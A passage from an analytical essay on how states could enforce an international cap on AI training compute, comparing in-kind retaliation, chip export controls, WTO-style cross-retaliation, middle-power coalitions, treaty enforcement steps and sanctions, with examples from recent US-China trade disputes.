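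Although a restart is a reply in kind, it meets hardly any of these conditions. B would know what had provoked it, but it has no ceiling and no natural end. An unannounced matched step is not much better until it is over, and by then B may already have answered it.

Governments can use arms programmes as signals if they publicise them well. President Kennedy raised the American defence budget in 1961 during the dispute over Berlin, and Khrushchev quickly announced Soviet increases without making clear what the money would buy. Schelling compares the exchange to a negotiation in pantomime. Each side recognised that the other was replying, but both ended up with larger budgets.

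### Can a cross-domain reply look like a matching one?

A matching reply is the clearest, but it may be too weak. The United States depends on satellites more than any other country, so an enemy might gladly lose its own to destroy American ones. Gurantz therefore looks for targets on the ground that an opponent would still associate with an attack in space. A ground station that controls satellites is the easiest case because its connection to space is obvious.

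For less obvious targets, a state would have to create the connection. It could set a precedent by using the same penalty so often that everyone recognises it. An expert whom the Atlantic Council (2021) consulted noted that the United States already routinely answers cyber operations with limited measures such as sanctions and indictments. States could also agree on what counts as a fitting reply. Or one state could repeatedly declare how it views a type of act, as the Kennedy administration did during the Cuban missile crisis when it announced that it would regard a missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States.

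Gurantz has doubts about all of these. Building a precedent in space would be escalatory, and rivals would not sign an agreement about reprisals. That leaves a long campaign of declarations, diplomatic ceremonies and military exercises, which the opponent has a strong incentive to reject or pretend not to understand. It would be especially hard to persuade anyone that a lethal strike is a fitting response to the loss of an unmanned satellite. The same is probably true of a lethal strike in response to a training run.

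Precedent is even less promising for AI, because states could learn what a penalty means only by watching several breaches and replies, and an agreement might not survive that many.

Manzo (2011), in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*, proposes judging a reply by its real-world effects, whatever domain it takes place in. Suppose an enemy disables American reconnaissance satellites. The United States could replace them with aircraft, but only if it first destroyed the enemy's air defences. By Manzo's standard this could be proportionate, since it would restore the reconnaissance the United States had lost. But the enemy would see its territory bombed after it had attacked only satellites. Manzo concedes that the enemy might find the response arbitrary unless both sides had worked out beforehand how such acts compare. Even then it might regard the bombing as an escalation,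 though it would have expected it.

By the same standard, an identical reply can be too small. If China depends less on satellites than the United States does, destroying one Chinese satellite in return for one American satellite harms China less. Manzo still thinks that rivals would agree most easily about symmetrical replies, because a reply in another domain requires a common measure of harm.

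An effects-based standard is attractive for AI because it could cover forbidden research, which A cannot easily match. If B developed an algorithm that trained the same model with a third of the computation, the parties could treat it like a training run at three times the cap. But they would need to agree on the saving, and published estimates of a single year's algorithmic progress differ by a factor of 20. The effects of an oversized model are no easier to measure while B controls access to it.

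### What chip controls already mean

Of the cross-domain replies, chip controls come closest to looking like a matching one. A training run depends on chips roughly as a satellite depends on a ground station, so cutting B's chip supply needs little explanation.

The United States has restricted chip sales to China for years as part of their general competition, so China might see new restrictions after a Chinese breach as a continuation of that policy. Past practice would also give China no reason to expect the restrictions to end once it complied again.

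An agreement could help B distinguish retaliation from normal policy by setting a baseline for chip sales. The United States might promise to permit the sale of a certain number of chips each year, and to reduce that number only after a breach and for a stated period. B could then compare any cut with the promised number.

The parties would also have to settle how large a cut is proportionate. If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and B uses 10²⁵, the excess is 9 × 10²⁴. At the speed assumed above, that is a year's work for about 700 H100 chips, which would have cost about $22 million in 2025. A ban on all advanced chips would be far out of proportion to that excess computation. If the run gave B a large military advantage, though, a much harsher cut might be proportionate to the effect. A would be tempted to choose whichever measure, computation or effect, justified the reply it already wanted, so the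 two states would do better to agree on one before any breach.

### Listing the replies in advance

A treaty could go further and state the reply to each type of breach. It might answer a training run up to ten times over the cap by allowing the other party to train one model of the same size within six months, under inspection. If a party refused inspectors, the treaty might reduce its chip deliveries by a fixed amount until it let them in. A's matching step would then not be a breach, since B had consented to it. The training allowances that Heitzig and colleagues' rule suggests would work this way, with each year's overrun setting the next year's limits.

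Gurantz dismissed negotiated definitions for space because governments would be unlikely to agree on how others may punish them. This objection is weaker for AI limits, since states negotiating one would already be discussing enforcement. But each state would still have to accept penalties against itself, and would favour penalties that hurt the other side more.

A government can also announce a formula without its rival's consent, as Britain did in 1912. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, told Parliament that Britain would keep 60% more modern battleships than Germany as long as Germany stuck to its declared programme, and would build two ships for every one Germany added to it. Schelling contrasts this with American practice in the 1960s, when the government never said how its missile plans would change if the Soviet Union built more. Churchill's formula was easy to understand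 and gave Germany a reason not to add ships. It also committed Britain to building faster than Germany, so a clear formula need not be mild.

Dauntless Space similarly proposes public escalation ladders that pair different attacks on satellites with equivalent replies in other domains. Official policy has mostly avoided such commitments. JAPCC's *Thresholds in Cyber and in Space* explains that NATO decides case by case whether a cyberattack or an attack in space triggers its mutual defence clause. The United States declared in 2017 that it would choose the time, place, manner and domain of its response to attacks in space. Gurantz suspects that the government may not have decided what it would do.

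Vagueness has some advantages, because a published penalty can help a state work out whether a breach is worth it. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested, in deliberately shocking terms, that the United States publish a "price list" of the Soviet cities it would destroy if Moscow invaded particular countries. Anne-Marie Slaughter writes in an introduction to Schelling's book that Schelling disagreed with the idea. An AI treaty would list far milder penalties, but B could still make that calculation, and it could stockpile chips before a breach if it knew that the penalty would be a cut in deliveries. The treaty could make this harder by raising the penalty for repeated breaches and by leaving the parties free to go beyond the list in extreme cases. Each exception would make the reply harder to predict.

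A list also doesn't settle who decides that a breach has occurred. If A can decide alone, B may suspect that A invented the breach to get permission for a larger model. If both must agree, as they might on a council of the United States and China, the accused state can block the finding. Manzo warns that no shared framework can prescribe a response to every situation, and a disputed breach is probably the situation that would matter most. A treaty might let inspectors from other countries decide and apply the listed reply automatically once they reported a breach, but the two powers would have to trust those inspectors with the right to lift the cap.

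## When the wronged state lacks the compute to answer in kind

A retaliation listed in a treaty only helps a state that can carry it out. Suppose the treaty lets state A answer state B's training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with one of the same size. That run would take about a month on 10,000 H100 chips, more than nine months on 1,000, and almost eight years on 100. B knows that lifting the cap for a state with so few chips changes very little.

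China and the United States both have plenty of chips by this standard, but the gap between them is wide enough to affect how each could respond to the other.

### The size of the gap

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity as equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of roughly 3% to 12%. They estimated how much power the buildings can use from the cooling units visible in satellite images, and inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales.

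Two sites are too few to represent two countries, and Chinese companies also use foreign chips. But the gap in chip production is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip is also about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of compute is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

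Even so, China could match a modest breach. At the speed assumed for the H100, Horinger could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under four days. But it could not keep up in a race, because it would need about three and a half years to match three months of training by an American company on Colossus 2. Whether A has enough compute to respond in kind therefore depends on the size of B's breach. A low cap helps the weaker state, because more states can match a breach that only slightly exceeds it.

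The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In cybersecurity, open-weight models lag by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

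Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, so the figure depends partly on when it is measured. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

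China is only months behind the United States despite having much less hardware, partly because export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out. A state can also concentrate its chips in one project, which AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considers the way for China to catch up or even take the lead. Chinese developers have also learned a great deal from American models, but they might not be able to count on this after a breach. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the US government and American AI companies were already clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. A lag of a few months in ordinary competition could become much longer in a race after an agreement collapsed.

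### Chips, electricity, know-how and time

China is mainly short of chips. US export controls keep out the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Somala and Bye expect no Chinese equivalent until after 2030. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is also scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be 11 times as large in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

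Renting chips abroad is quicker than making them, but the supplier can end the rental. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia was imposing a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas cloud partners. If A planned to answer a breach with rented chips, B might cut off A's access before its run started.

Electricity is a much smaller problem for China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity there and 56 in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's rapid construction of power plants as its main strength in the race. Other states might have the opposite problem, with enough money for chips but no power to run them.

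A shortage of know-how is harder to measure. China has engineers who can train leading models, but the software for its own chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that Chinese developers will therefore prefer Western chips when they can get them. A country that had bought its first large cluster might not even have anyone who had trained a model on that scale.

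Even a state with money, power and engineers may not have enough time to build the compute it needs to respond. Workers began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running in June 2025. Buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which allows three months for installing the servers. Since A's response window may be a year or less, A cannot wait for a breach before it starts to build.

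B can make some of these shortages worse after its breach. It can stop selling chips to A the same day, but it can do little about A's power stations or engineers.

### What the gap does to each side's incentives

Suppose B is the state with more compute. In the simple yearly example, each state got 1 from a race, and B kept to the cap if it gave next year at least half the weight of this year. With more compute, B would expect to win most races, so suppose a race gives it 2.5. B then keeps to the cap only if it gives next year at least 0.8 times the weight of this year. If a race gives B 3 or more, it is no worse for B than the agreement, and the threat of a race will not deter B however patient it is.

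A's threat to race also becomes harder to believe. In Gan's game, A restarted because it expected half the control over advanced AI. If the other numbers stay the same, a restart stops being worthwhile once A expects less than a third, because that share no longer justifies the cost of development and the added danger.

B can still deter A by threatening to retaliate in kind, because B can easily outbuild A. An agreement enforced only in kind would therefore bind the weaker state more tightly than the stronger one. A might want it anyway, since a cap removes much of B's advantage while it holds, but that also gives A a lot to lose from ending it.

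A penalty in another domain doesn't depend on A's chips, but if A cannot race at all, the penalty has to outweigh B's gain in every year that B breaks the cap. A may be too weak to impose such a penalty alone, a familiar problem in trade.

### The order of retaliation in trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) range from the United States to islands with fewer than 100,000 people, and all of them may retaliate if another member ignores a ruling. Article 22.3 of the WTO's dispute settlement understanding sets the order in which a wronged state must look for something to suspend:

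1. It should first seek to suspend its obligations in the same sector as the violation.
2. If it considers that impracticable or ineffective, it may turn to another sector under the same agreement.
3. If that would not work either, and the circumstances are serious enough, it may suspend obligations under a different WTO agreement.

Separate agreements cover goods, services and intellectual property. All goods count as one sector, so a state that answers a violation over bananas with a duty on handbags is still at the first step, retaliation within the same sector. Trade lawyers call retaliation in another sector or under another agreement "cross-retaliation."

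The same article limits retaliation at every step. Retaliation must be equivalent to the harm and end when the violation does. A state that goes beyond the first step must give reasons, which arbitrators will check if the other side objects. They also check the amount of retaliation but may not examine the nature of the measures. The violator cannot veto the authorisation, because members can refuse it only by consensus, which would have to include the complaining state. The complaining state also cannot decide for itself that a violation has occurred.

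An AI agreement could adopt a similar order. A would first get permission to exceed the cap by as much as B had. If A showed that it could not use the permission, it could suspend another duty under the agreement, and in serious cases a duty under another treaty. WTO members must also try to negotiate compensation before they retaliate. For AI, B might compensate A with computing time in B's data centres, which would let A match the breach. But B would be reluctant to help train a rival's model, and A would be reluctant to train it on hardware that B could monitor.

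### Bananas, gambling and cotton

Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, was among the countries that won a WTO case in 1997 against European import rules favouring former colonies. When the EU's revised rules also broke WTO rules, Ecuador asked to retaliate for $450 million a year. In March 2000 arbitrators allowed $201.6 million. Ecuador bought so little from Europe that tariffs would barely have hurt European exporters, and tariffs on machinery or raw materials would have harmed its own industry. The arbitrators therefore let it retaliate in other areas for the amount it could not reach through tariffs, including by withdrawing intellectual property protection from European sound recordings and industrial designs.

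Ecuador never used this right. It reached an understanding with the EU in April 2001 that improved its access to the European market, although the wider dispute over banana tariffs continued until a settlement in 2009. It is hard to say how much Ecuador's threat contributed to the 2001 understanding, because the United States had won the same case and been charging 100% duties on $191.4 million of European goods a year since 1999.

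Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling, which had damaged one of its few large industries. It asked for $3.44 billion a year. In December 2007 the arbitrators awarded $21 million a year, which it could collect by suspending American intellectual property rights. WTO members formally authorised this in January 2013. Antigua talked of selling American films and music without paying their owners. US officials called this government-authorised piracy and warned that it would scare off foreign investors. More than a decade later, Antigua had neither used the right nor obtained a settlement.

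Brazil got more out of a similar threat. After winning a case against American cotton subsidies, it announced in 2010 that it would impose about $829 million in retaliation, partly against intellectual property and services. The United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to settle the dispute. Brazil was a much larger market than Ecuador or Antigua and had published a list of targets before the deadline, so American companies had good reason to take the threat seriously.

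Many lawyers consider WTO retaliation ineffective, and Taylor, a law professor, finds that losing governments have avoided compliance for long periods and sometimes for good. *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025) counters that retaliation can serve other purposes, including a settlement that both sides accept. Brazil clearly succeeded by that standard, but the United States was in effect paying it to tolerate subsidies that broke the rules. A similar settlement over AI would compensate A and leave B's oversized model running, so it might calm the dispute without restoring the restraint.

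The WTO timetable would be too slow for a fast breach. Under the rules, a complaint can take 12 months to reach a final ruling with an appeal. The violator may then get another 15 months to comply, and arbitration over retaliation can add two more, for a total of 29 months. The actual cases took longer. A violator that complies just before its deadline faces no retaliation. In a dispute over bananas, the harm at least stops growing once the rules change, but if B deleted its model after 27 months, it would already have had more than two years to use it for research.

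Arbitrators would also struggle to value the harm from an oversized training run. Antigua claimed more than 160 times what arbitrators awarded it, even though its claim was for lost revenue in an existing industry.

### What states without compute can withhold

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic components, and it restricted exports during its trade dispute with the United States in 2025. Such restrictions can do harm within months, but they would probably affect carmakers and arms manufacturers before they slowed any data centre. The United States might therefore see them as an attack on its economy or military rather than as retaliation for a training run.

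Chip inputs are more closely related to the breach. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its processors, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most high-bandwidth memory. The American build-out depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, though none of them leads in frontier AI.

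This leverage mainly affects chips that have not been made yet. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, B could finish its oversized run on the chips it already had and might not run short for years. Withholding spare parts and repair engineers from existing factories would work sooner, and stopping shipments of finished memory would work sooner still. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch machines contain American components, so Washington could retaliate against all three countries.

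A large market is another source of leverage. The EU, with about 450 million people, could quickly bar the AI services of any company that had broken the cap, and the penalty would fall on the company responsible. European businesses that relied on those services would also suffer, especially if B's models were much better than the alternatives. A small state could copy Ecuador's plan and stop protecting the software and trade secrets of B's AI companies. This would cost it less than a tariff, but it would risk the kind of warning that Antigua received.

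Forethought recommends that middle powers (states with some economic or military weight but no leading AI programme) build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors. Powerful AI can't do much in the physical world without these industries, so they should become more valuable as AI improves. They also take years to build, so building them would help a state respond to future breaches but not to one that has already happened.

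### A coalition of middle powers

Few states could impose a large enough penalty alone. In 2025 the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI proposed that middle powers combine their leverage to prevent any state, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Together, the EU and India would just about meet both thresholds.

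Members of the agreement would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to states outside a shared verification system, and would limit imports of AI services from non-members. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, they would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would tie each measure to a published red line, so the target could predict the penalty. Because all members would act at once, the target would have to spread any retaliation across the whole group.

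The plan is aimed at states that have never accepted a limit as well as those that break one, but it would suit a wronged state with little compute. It would also spread the dispute to trade and finance and, at its most severe, to war.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the proposal an honest account of what such a strategy would take, but sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. Leicht thinks the topic is too polarised at home and control over domestic development is too important to Washington.

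Another critic objected that the United States could press the members one at a time. The agreement relies on them sharing the cost of retaliation, but the United States could threaten one country's exports or offer another a favourable deal, and the first to leave would get the best terms. The critic also doubted that economic penalties would stop a government that expected superintelligence within two to five years, since it would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage.

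The authors accepted much of this. They had not had time to deal with pressure on individual members in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. On timing, they replied that economic measures could still slow a superpower's programme and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. They also concede in the proposal that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close. This follows from the assumption in their earlier *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow.

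Penalties for leaving would be hard to carry out. Members already losing trade with the United States would also have to give up trade with a former partner, and Barrett's work on environmental treaties suggests large groups can credibly threaten only small punishments. The paper's better answer is that members must be deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expects superintelligence to end its independence even in the best case would be hard to buy off. One that joined for milder reasons might take an early American offer, and each departure would leave the remaining members with a larger share of the cost.

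## Export controls and sanctions as a reply

The United States or China could hurt a rival's economy without first forming a coalition. If B breaches the cap, A can announce within days that it will block chip exports to B, close its AI services to B's companies or freeze their money abroad. These measures may take much longer to affect B's AI programme, and B can benefit from a breach within months.

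### What each measure takes away, and when

Chip controls reduce B's supply of new chips but don't stop it from using the ones it already has. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. But it let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they had installed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance did not define which operators qualified.

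New restrictions also take time to apply. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on chip sales to overseas data centres in November 2026 but gave companies with pending or ongoing sales 90 days to get licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). That is long enough for 10,000 H100s to complete three training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

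Rented chips are an exception, because their owner can cut off B's access the same day. This could matter a great deal to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute from overseas data centres by the end of 2027 and get another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

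Controls on chipmaking equipment take effect later still. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, whereas equipment can add to a country's output for many. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict equipment more tightly than chips. They worry that a state might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. Equipment controls might determine how B fared in a race several years later, but they would hardly affect a breach that brought benefits within a year.

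A can withdraw access to its models faster. Its companies can close customer accounts in B within hours, which would hurt B's developers if they relied on A's models to write code or produce training data. A can also ban exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced such a control for certain advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it that May. Neither measure takes back a model B has already copied, and B can run its own oversized model without A's help.

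Financial sanctions can also hurt immediately. If A freezes a company's foreign assets and stops banks from dealing with it, the company's investors and managers have a reason to press for compliance. The pressure is probably strongest when a company has broken the cap and its government merely failed to stop it, because a government running its own secret project can pay engineers and power stations in its own currency.

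### How much time an embargo buys

Gan's model of the AI race gives a rough idea of how much an embargo would slow B. In the model, B makes progress through its own research and through ideas that spread from A. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles in a year while compute quadruples. Those ideas close roughly a tenth of B's remaining gap with A each month.

Gan shows that a follower takes longer to catch up if it loses either source of progress, but does not simulate an embargo in response to a breach. Running the same equation for B with one or both sources cut off gives the following times:

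| What A cuts off | Months until B overtakes A, if A acts on the first day | If A acts six months into the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 |
| Growth in B's compute | 15 | 13 |
| Ideas spreading from A | 20 | 14 |
| Both | 39 | 16 |

If A discovers the breach after six months and imposes a perfect chip embargo, it gains about one month. Even that assumes B cannot make or smuggle any more chips. Two years into the pause, a perfect embargo from the first day of a breach would extend A's response window only from 5.7 months to about 6.6.

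Cutting off ideas does more, because most of B's early progress comes from them. The two measures also reinforce each other, since B has to rely on its own research once the ideas stop. But A can't easily cut off ideas already in published papers or downloadable models, so the 20 and 39 months are best cases. A would gain the most from having both measures ready before a breach, because a six-month delay removes most of their benefit.

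An embargo that is too slow to force B to stop might still persuade B to do so. How likely that is depends on what B loses by continuing.

### The enforcement steps in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty relies on economic pressure before force. A party that suspects a violation first asks the other party for an explanation. The other party has to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting party can take the matter to the Executive Council and request a short-notice inspection. Once the Council approves the inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site.

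If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend forcible action. Except in emergencies, the parties are supposed to try measures such as trade or asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force.

The fixed deadlines add up to about a week, compared with the 29 months that WTO rules allow for a dispute. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But the Council must agree by consensus to an inspection, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The Council can only call for sanctions, so if China broke the cap, the United States would still have to decide whether to give up trade with it.

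The draft leaves almost no room for an in-kind reply. None of the listed steps lets the wronged state exceed the cap, and a state that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, so it would leave without the hardware needed for a race. This makes sense if, as MIRI believes, superintelligence would threaten everyone no matter who built it. But deterrence then depends entirely on sanctions and the threat of force behind them.

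### A sanction compared with a restart

The calculations below use Gan's payoffs to estimate how severe a sanction would have to be. They extend Gan's game, which contains no sanctions, and are no more reliable than its illustrative inputs.

Suppose A discovers B's breach in time. If A restarts its own programme, B's payoff is 1.0 instead of the 3.2 it would get from an unanswered breach. A sanction that leaves A's programme paused must therefore lower B's payoff by 2.2 to deter B as well as a restart does.

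A penalty of 2.2 is very large. In the game, everything B has apart from control over AI is worth 1, or 0.8 after allowing for the 20% risk of catastrophe when one state races. If that includes B's ordinary economy, A could ruin the whole economy and still fall well short of 2.2. The rest of the penalty would have to come from reducing B's expected control over AI, so the sanction would have to slow B's AI programme. Chip controls do this to some extent, but a tariff on cars would not.

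With better monitoring, A can deter B with a smaller sanction. B gains 0.7 from a breach that A never punishes, so the loss from the sanction has to be at least 0.7 divided by the chance that A imposes it. That comes to 2.2 at a 32% chance and 1.4 at 50%. A could also impose a sanction after its response window has closed, when a restart would come too late. Monitoring with a 32% chance of exposing the breach within 12 months has about a 68% chance of exposing it within 36. If a late sanction hurt B as much as an early one, a loss of about 1.0 would be enough. But by then B might have a large enough lead in AI to ignore the sanction or retaliate.

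A also has to decide what happens if B stops. If A lifts every penalty as soon as B complies, deterrence fails, as it does when A forgives a breach. But if A lifts nothing, B has no reason to stop. A could solve this by combining a fixed penalty for the breach with an embargo that ends when B complies. With a 32% chance of discovery, the fixed penalty would have to impose a loss of 1.5 on B to deter the breach. The embargo would have to add 0.7 to make stopping worthwhile, so the total is again 2.2.

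For A, sanctions look more attractive. Suppose a sanction costs A 0.1. If it brings B back under the cap, A gets 2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4. If it fails and A goes on waiting, A gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A restart gives A 1.0. If p is the probability that the sanction works, A should prefer the sanction when

2.4p + 0.5(1 − p) > 1.0,

or when p is above about 26%. The threshold rises quickly with the cost to A, but it falls if A can try the sanction first and still restart in time:

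| Cost of the sanction to A | Chance of success needed if A cannot restart later | Chance needed if A still can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 74% | 67% |

The sanction's cost to A includes any retaliation by B. A small state might be unable to hurt A, but China could restrict exports of rare earths, so a cost of 0.1 is probably too low when the United States sanctions China. If this cost is low and A has time to see whether the sanction works, A should nearly always try it before restarting development. A has less time as the pause goes on, and some of it passes before A discovers the breach.

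### How often sanctions succeed

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues judged that sanctions had been at least partly successful in about a third of the cases they studied since the First World War. The success rate was about half when the sanctioning state wanted a modest policy change and about 30% when it wanted a major one. All three rates are above A's 26% threshold, though the last only just.

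In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition of the same study, which had listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five. In many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never given in. Pape's count gives a success rate of about 4%, which is too low for A even if it can restart later.

The two estimates differ mainly because Hufbauer and colleagues counted partial results as successes if sanctions had contributed to them. A's threshold assumes that B returns fully to the cap, so Pape's stricter standard is closer to what A needs. A might do better with a narrower demand, such as that B let inspectors return or move the oversized model into a monitored facility.

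Both estimates leave out most threats that worked, because the sanctions never took effect. Daniel Drezner, in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), found that many disputes ended at the threat stage and that these brought larger concessions. A target that would give in has good reason to do so before the sanctions begin, so success rates for threats are a better guide to whether B will breach, while rates for imposed sanctions are a better guide to what A can expect after a breach.

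If B knew the penalty and breached anyway, it probably thought it could withstand the harm. It may also have thought that A would not notice the breach or would not carry out the threat. In that case, A could still succeed with a second threat that gave B a deadline and showed that A was ready to act.

In most of the historical cases, a large economy pressured a much smaller one. Even then, sanctions often failed when the target considered its programme vital. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons programme despite UN sanctions. Sanctions on Iran did contribute to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Neither case is strong evidence of how a superpower would behave if it expected AI to give it a decisive advantage.

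### Chips, minerals and drones since 2022

The United States and China have been restricting exports to each other for several years. This record shows how each government responds when the other restricts its trade, but not whether controls can restore an AI development limit, because neither country had agreed to one.

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment. It updated the rules a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and tightened them again in December 2024. China responded that month by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products from chips to military equipment. China's response was in kind in the sense that it answered one export control with another, and its connection to the American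 measure was easy to see.

The dispute spread in 2025 when, after the United States raised tariffs, China put export controls on rare earths. The controls also reduced supplies to other countries, according to Fortune, and The Straits Times credits them with helping to make Washington back down. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea that autumn. China suspended its minerals ban, and the United States suspended a rule that would have applied its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that the United States has since extended its suspension of the rule to 10 January 2027.

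Both governments thus used their export controls, which had intensified the dispute, as concessions they could offer when they wanted to end it.

In August 2026 China announced countermeasures that *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) described as its widest set since the Busan truce. The United States had banned imports of Chinese drones and added 43 Chinese companies to a list that blocks goods made with forced labour. According to the Associated Press's *China announces countermeasures against Washington* (2026), China began reviewing drone exports to the United States case by case and banned dealings with six American entities. It also banned a testing company that had worked with the agency behind the drone restrictions.

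The drone controls were clearly a response to the drone ban, and the ban on the testing company was also obviously connected to it. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said that it was acting with restraint, asked the United States to withdraw its measures and warned of more sanctions if Washington added new ones. Washington could therefore see what China was responding to and what would make the dispute worse. Xi still went to Washington the following month, and the two leaders extended the truce by two months from its 10 November expiry date (Reuters, *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods*, 2026).

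The November chip rule tightened controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies abroad and required licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

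China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November, which would have restored the ban without a new announcement. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 10 January. The Straits Times quotes Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University, as saying that Beijing was trying to keep the AI dispute from spreading while preserving its ability to escalate later.

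On this evidence, economic retaliation need not keep escalating. Both governments held back when they valued their wider relationship, and both kept some measures in reserve. But the calm may depend on temporary conditions. Xi has a domestic reason to want stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and the truce must be renewed again within weeks. Neither government faced an AI model in these rounds that it thought could give the other lasting control. A government that did might be much less willing to wait.

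### Can a control already in use still be a threat?

A threat works only if the target can avoid the penalty by complying. The stated purpose of the November rule is to make it harder for companies from China and other restricted countries to train advanced models with American chips. It applies however China behaves, so China would not escape it by keeping to a cap.

The rule's threshold is close in scale to proposed caps. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the threshold for certain data-centre access is 12 million units of processing performance, roughly equal to 760 H100s. A cluster of that size could reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks. The United States could therefore use similar thresholds to enforce a cap, but it has already imposed them for other reasons.

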